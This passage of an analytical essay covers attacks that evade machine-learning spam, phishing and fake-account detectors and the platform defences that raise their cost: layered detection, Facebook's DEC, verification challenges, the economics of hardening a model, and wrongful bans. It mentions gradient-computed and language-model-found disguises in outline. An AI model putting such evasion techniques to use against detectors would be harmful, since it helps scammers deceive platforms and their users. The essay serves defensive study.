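The experiments also exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they let the attacker change the model's measurements freely and never check whether real traffic could produce the altered values. The papers give good reasons to expect fewer gradient attacks on networks than on spam filters, but they provide much less evidence about how often intruders get through by simpler means.

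### What practitioners have encountered

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of people who build and run machine-learning systems, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners had encountered both evasion and poisoning. They also cite 15 earlier interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks. Practitioners who dismissed a type of attack as irrelevant often said that the way they used their model made the attack infeasible.

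A later survey helps explain that answer. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion.

| Queries that outsiders could make | Share of practitioners |
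|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with black-box attacks, most of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few practitioners reported a number in that range. Most of these systems would allow an attacker either almost no testing or as much as they like. At least half would not have allowed the 320 queries that the contest winners used.

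The practitioners worked in many industries, including healthcare and car manufacturing, and only about one in seven worked in cybersecurity. Many of their models may have had no adversary. A low rate of attacks across such a group would be weak evidence about spam filters or malware detectors, which deal every day with people who have a reason to attack them.

Practitioners may also fail to recognise an attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that they lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems or respond to them. Only five had a working knowledge of the subject, according to Yuan and colleagues' summary. People at such organisations may therefore report that nobody has attacked their models only because they did not notice the attacks.

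### Evasion that leaves no record

This suggests a general reply to Apruzzese and colleagues. If a sophisticated attack succeeds, the detector raises no alert and nobody reports an incident. Investigators would then see mainly the clumsy attempts and wrongly conclude that all attackers are clumsy.

The reply is convincing as a criticism of the incident search, which is very weak evidence of how often evasion happens. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Someone has to notice a failure, understand that a machine-learning model was involved, and report it. That is unlikely to happen when a phishing page gets past a detector and steals one password, whether the phisher computed a gradient or blurred a logo. The researchers identified no adversarial examples of either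 kind in the database, but they soon found likely cases of the simple kind in their own data from the security company.

The reply is less convincing about the phishing pages, which came from a company's own records, so nobody had to report them. A page with a very good disguise could still have escaped by scoring too low to reach the analysts. But simple disguises can also score low, and there is no particular reason to think that only computed ones did.

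The sample is also only weak evidence that computed disguises were rare. If 3% of the pages had used them, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. But the 100 pages weren't a random sample, and someone looking at a screenshot could easily miss a subtle change to the pixels. On a slide near the end of their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

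Successful attacks also tend to leave traces. People report phishing emails that got past every filter, victims notice missing money, and analysts collect malware from infected computers. These discoveries don't depend on the detector that failed. If criminals had widely copied the attack on Cylance, for example, analysts could have found the game's text in malware samples. A spy who quietly copies files and leaves, though, may never give anyone a reason to look.

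A lack of recorded cases isn't evidence for sophisticated attacks either, since someone who believes in them could always say that the attackers were too good to catch. The effort and expense of such attacks are a better reason to expect few of them, at least while simple tricks still work, because that reason doesn't depend on what anyone recorded.

Computed disguises may be starting to take less skill and effort. The phishing samples and the contest date from 2021 to 2023, when an attacker needed either expertise or the patience to learn an attack program. In *EvoHarmBench*, language models found the disguises with no expert choosing each change. If criminals can also hand the skilled work to language models, a computed disguise will become easier to make relative to a blurred logo, and old samples of phishing pages won't reflect that change.

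## Defences that make evasion cost more

If people disguise posts because it is profitable, a defence that reduces the profit should lead them to do it less, or differently. In the scam example, the expected gain was the chance of getting through times the value of the post, minus the cost of altering it and the expected loss on detection, or p × V − k − (1 − p) × D. A defence can change any of these terms, or make a working disguise harder to find. Most of the published results come from Facebook, which could watch attackers respond but also had an interest in reporting success.

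### Layers and delay

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The early layers stop mass attempts, including the automated testing that many laboratory attacks depend on. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

Each extra layer lowers p. Suppose four layers each miss 30% of disguised posts. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of the posts would pass all four, but if whatever fools one layer also fools the others, 30% would pass. Mixing methods should keep the share closer to 0.8%, because blurring a picture doesn't hide that an account is posting every few seconds.

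Layered defences work only if each layer examines the input independently. One Gmail scanner examined only the files that another model assigned to it, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed the scanner by fooling that model.

Facebook's system also takes time to reach a decision, because it combines results from several layers. Most spammers and scammers create accounts in bulk and can look for differences between those that get banned and those that survive, according to Ars Technica's *How do you keep an AI’s behavior from becoming predictable?* (2020). If a ban comes long after the post that caused it, the spammer has many more differences to consider, which makes a disguise harder to find. But if the post stays up in the meantime, it can earn money, and a pirated boxing match may be over before the ban arrives.

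### Judging an account by its connections

Facebook uses hand-written rules and machine learning to block many fake accounts before they become active, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*. Another system, Deep Entity Classification (DEC), looks for the ones that get through.

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains why its system, DEC, ignores most of an account's own attributes. One experimental spam model relied heavily on whether a user had posted a web link. It flagged almost everyone who had, and a spammer who worked this out could have put the address in a picture instead.

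DEC looks at the friends, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, and usually at whatever is connected to those. It summarises these with averages, percentiles and similar statistics, producing more than 20,000 features per account. A spammer can easily lie about their own age, but they would have to change the combined ages of 50 friends by 50 years to move the friends' average age by one year.

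Facebook trained DEC in two stages because human labels are expensive. A neural network first learned from more than 30 million accounts that users, rules or other systems had flagged, and a larger number that seemed innocent. The network produced a short numerical summary of each account. A second model then learned from the summaries of 240,000 accounts that people had labelled.

A spammer could try to control the connected accounts too, by creating a large group of fake friends, but this raises k. The group looks suspiciously isolated if it has no links to real users, and if it does have them, DEC's features draw on real people whose behaviour the spammer doesn't control.

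Xu and colleagues compared DEC with a model that used only an account's own behaviour, on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At 95% precision, meaning that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, DEC found half of the abusive accounts. The behaviour-only model couldn't reach that precision at any threshold.

Xu and colleagues also measured DEC in use for a month, with reviewers labelling 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day. On average, 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Adding back the accounts that DEC had caught raises the share to 5.2%, so they credit DEC with a 27% reduction in the share of abusive accounts.

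The 5.2% estimates what would have happened without DEC, assuming that attackers would have created the same accounts. If spammers replace the accounts they lose, some accounts in the total exist only because DEC removed others, and the real reduction is smaller. If DEC discouraged some spammers from trying, the real reduction is larger.

Facebook had previously reported that attackers adapted to new detection systems within hours, but Xu and colleagues say there were no such reports after DEC's launch. During the month they measured, DEC's precision never fell below 97%, and its share of the detection work didn't shrink. This is what we would expect from attackers' incentives when features are hard to fake. However, a month is a short test, and slow adaptation might have gone unreported.

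DEC also has less data to use when an account has few connections. Xu and colleagues reply that such accounts do less harm, which is probably true of spam sent to friends. The argument is less convincing for the advertisers on Tieba, who posted in public threads from accounts they expected to lose.

Another Facebook system, described in *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020), updates the probability that an account is fake each time somebody accepts or rejects one of its friend requests. A spammer can write a better profile but can't make those decisions for strangers. In a simplified example, 10% of new accounts are fake, and people reject 70% of requests from fake accounts and 30% of those from real ones. Three rejections in a row then raise the probability that an account is fake from 10% to about 59%.

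### How attackers respond to a new defence

Platforms normally test a defence on a small group of users first. Xu and colleagues warn that this can make the defence look better than it is, because attackers have no incentive to change their methods when only a few of their accounts are affected. They adapt after the full launch, and the defence then performs worse.

In the scam example, finding a disguise cost $500 and added $1.10 to the expected gain from each post. If a scammer sends 10,000 posts and the new filter covers 1% of them, a disguise would add only $110, less than it costs to find, so the scammer ignores the filter. When the filter covers all 10,000, the same disguise adds $11,000 and is worth finding. The attackers' delay in evading a new filter is therefore evidence that they respond to costs.

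Facebook found a way to detect when attackers adapt to its verification system, which asks suspected fake accounts to pass a challenge, such as confirming a phone number. After launching a new challenge, engineers withheld it from a small share of accounts and kept comparing those accounts with the rest. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook ran more than 120 experiments in under a year, and that this monitoring uncovered three cases in which attackers eventually adapted. The paper doesn't describe the adaptations, and three is a minimum because the monitoring software made many mistakes.

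Between July and September 2018, reviewers labelled fewer of the accounts that passed the challenges as abusive, and more as too inactive to judge. Kozlov and colleagues suggest that attackers were letting accounts "sleep" in response to better detection elsewhere on Facebook. If so, some of the abuse that seemed to disappear could only have been postponed. These studies follow attackers only within Facebook, so they can't show how many moved to other platforms.

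### Other ways to raise the cost

| Defence | What it changes for the attacker | A likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on queries | Raises the cost of finding a disguise | Practise on another model |
| Phone checks and account bans | Raises D, the loss on detection | Buy or hijack accounts |
| Frequent retraining | Shortens the time a disguise keeps working | Search again after each change |
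| Random human audits | Lowers p slightly | Make disguises that fool people too |
| Lawsuits | Raises D for people the platform can identify | Work through intermediaries or from abroad |

Query limits do little against an attacker who can practise on another model. But even unlimited practice helps only up to a point. Nasr and colleagues found that examining more possible changes at each step brought diminishing returns.

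A phone check takes an honest person about a minute, but someone with a thousand fake accounts has to pass it a thousand times. Platforms can also make the check harder when they are more suspicious. It doesn't stop a scammer whose account is valuable enough to justify the effort.

Retraining gives the attacker less time to recover the cost of a search. The scammer who spent $500 needs 455 posts to break even, which takes a little over two days at 200 posts a day. Retraining daily would make the search unprofitable if each update defeated the old disguise, but retraining every three months would hardly affect the scammer's profit.

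Kozlov and colleagues have some evidence on how quickly a fixed model goes out of date. They used one to judge which accounts that had passed a challenge were genuine, and its precision on genuine accounts fell from 76% to 25% in three months. A later model, retrained daily, fell from 71% to 61% in six months. But the two models used different signals, and neither banned anybody, so attackers had no direct reason to fool them. The comparison shows that accounts change quickly, but it doesn't show how much of that change is evasion.

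Audits mainly measure how much evasion the platform misses. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen posts that the system let through and find no evasion, the true rate among such posts is probably below 0.3%. This estimate is unreliable if the disguises also fool the reviewers. Auditing one post in a thousand barely changes any single scammer's chance of being caught.

The evidence on lawsuits is the weakest. Meta's suits against advertisers in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Brazil and China could cost those firms far more than a lost account. But Meta hasn't published figures showing whether similar advertisers became less active afterwards, and it changed its detection systems over the same period.

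### When hardening the model pays

Engineers can also train the model itself to resist adversarial examples, which raises k or lowers p. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies shouldn't. Hardened models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

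Their calculation compares the expected cost of errors. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, h the share of inputs that are hostile and z the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the hardened model makes mistakes on hostile inputs only as often as on others. If every error costs the same, the error rates are:

*ordinary model: (1 − h)(1 − A) + h*

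*hardened model: 1 − A + z*

The two models make the same number of errors when z = A × h, where z is the accuracy lost to hardening, A is the original model's accuracy on honest inputs, and h is the hostile share of inputs. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so hardening reduces total errors only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. At exactly 94.05%, either model would make about 595 errors in 10,000 inputs. The hardened model would catch about 94 more of the 100 attacks but misjudge about 94 more honest inputs.

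Raff and colleagues recognise that errors rarely cost the same. If a missed attack costs c_a and an ordinary error costs c_n, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy becomes:

*z = A × h × c_a / [(1 − h) × c_n + h × c_a]*

The table gives the lowest accuracy at which hardening would pay, starting from 95%.

| Hostile inputs | Errors cost the same | A missed attack costs ten times as much | An ordinary error costs ten times as much |
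|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 90.25% | 62.2% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 27.1% | 92.7% |

Hardening therefore looks much more worthwhile on a platform with many attackers, unless mistakes about honest users are very harmful. But some of these figures are absurd, because no platform should use a model that is wrong about most posts, even to stop every attack. Those figures result from assuming that hardening nearly always works.

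Suppose instead that 20% of inputs are hostile and hardening cuts the attackers' success rate from 80% to 70%. If errors on hostile and honest inputs do equal harm, the platform breaks even when it loses 2.5 points of accuracy on honest inputs, instead of 19. The acceptable loss depends as much on how well the hardening works as on the share of inputs that are hostile.

The cost of training matters less to a large platform. With 1% hostile inputs and a loss of 0.5 points, hardening would prevent 45 errors per 10,000 decisions. At that rate, it would prevent about 190 million errors across the 42.2 billion videos people posted on TikTok in one quarter. Even if training cost $10 million, that would be about five cents per error prevented.

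Raff and colleagues' formula also treats the share of hostile inputs as fixed. If the argument from incentives is right, a model that is easy to beat attracts more attackers, so an effective defence drives some away. The formula leaves out this benefit, which applies equally to defences outside the model.

### Do defences outside the model suit a large platform?

Raff and colleagues recommend defences that make evasion cost more because they can reduce attacks without making the model less accurate. A service can require a credit card or a security key before it accepts inputs, add hand-written rules, replace its model regularly and audit its decisions. For the facial-recognition fraud on China's tax system, which they say cost $77 million, they propose registering people in person and issuing each one a cryptographic key.

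They make an exception for Cylance's antivirus software, because anyone could get a copy to study. They also recommend hardening for organisations that offer attackers a high reward.

Raff and colleagues' argument applies only partly to a large social platform. The platform can keep its classifier on its own servers, limit testing and retrain often. But it can't register billions of people in person, and requiring a credit card would exclude many honest users. It also has many attackers, some of whom earn a lot, so by Raff and colleagues' criteria it should probably also consider hardening its classifier.

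One possible compromise is DEC, a machine-learning model that resists evasion mostly because it uses features that are hard to change, rather than because it was trained on adversarial examples. Facebook's sound-matching after Christchurch worked on a similar principle, since an uploader who had altered only the picture would have needed to alter the soundtrack too.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. A defence that only stops blurred logos from evading detection could still lead many phishers to look for an easier target.

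### Secrecy

In Pluralistic's *Content moderation is a security problem*, Cory Doctorow, a writer and technology campaigner, disputes platforms' claim that revealing how they enforce their policies would help people evade them. He compares their position to "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Security engineers distrust this practice because capable attackers eventually learn how the system works, while the people who depend on it still don't know its weaknesses.

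Doctorow concedes that secrecy stops some attackers, but objects that it works worst against the most persistent ones. Committed trolls, unlike their victims, have time to create throwaway accounts and learn the limits by trial and error. A harasser who knows the rules better can stay just inside them, provoke the victim into breaking one, and then report the violation.

Publishing a classifier is riskier than publishing a good encryption method. The encryption stays secure because the user keeps a secret key, and nobody knows a practical way to break it without the key. Attackers with a copy of the classifier could test disguises in private. Even Facebook's general description of its meme reader, Rosetta, prompted QAnon followers to try disguises.

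A platform can keep its model secret and still explain its rules. A user who learns which policy a post broke, and which part of the post broke it, can correct an honest mistake or contest a false accusation. The same explanation helps an evader somewhat, but much less than a score or a copy of the model would. Doctorow recommends the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for transparent and accountable moderation, as a first step.

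Facebook's papers show that partial disclosure is possible. Xu and colleagues explained how DEC uses connected accounts, but not how much weight it gives each feature. Kozlov and colleagues published whole decision trees but replaced the thresholds with letters. Google published Gmail's file sorter, though it later added a secret key to its own version. These defences don't depend entirely on secrecy, so their owners could describe them.

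Clearer rules might also stop some creators from altering acceptable posts without helping scammers much, since scammers usually know that what they are doing is banned.

### What stricter enforcement costs honest users

A Facebook employee told Fortune (2020) that keeping both false positives and false negatives low was "a very hard tradeoff". Even at DEC's precision of 97–98%, two or three million of every 100 million accounts it flagged would be wrongly flagged. Users can complete a challenge or ask for human review.

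Raising D by banning accounts can also close an honest business while doing little to a professional scammer. The scammer in the worked example loses only a $5 account. In March 2026, Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, faced losing accounts with nearly a million followers after Meta accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't request another review (Constantin, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, 2026, drawing on the New York Times).

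Attackers can turn enforcement against their victims. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but got them back only after the Times intervened.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The group behind it also sells or provides help recovering accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), so it has an interest in the problem. Signatures don't measure the error rate, and some signers may have deserved their bans. Meta says its older tools caused all five bans the Times asked about, which defends the new language models but not automated enforcement in general.

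Limits on rapid activity hinder spammers, but a legitimate organisation can look much like a spammer on its busiest day. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken down the account, as Wallace reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026).

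Other organisations have lost accounts without a clear reason. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, writes that the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. Reported cases can't show whether these groups are banned by mistake more often than others, and Meta's unclear explanations make the accusation hard to test. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that in June 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised "due process concerns" about account bans.

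Courts can make such mistakes expensive for the platform as well. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. In Raff and colleagues' terms, the threat of a fine raises c_n, the cost of an ordinary error, which makes a cautious model more attractive even if it lets more evasion through.

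Platforms can reduce the conflict by using penalties that an honest person can easily reverse. Kozlov and colleagues recommend challenges over outright bans because a detector with 99% precision could still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day on a platform with billions of users. Where a challenge isn't enough, human review can reverse mistaken penalties, but it costs more. Meta told the Brazilian court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.
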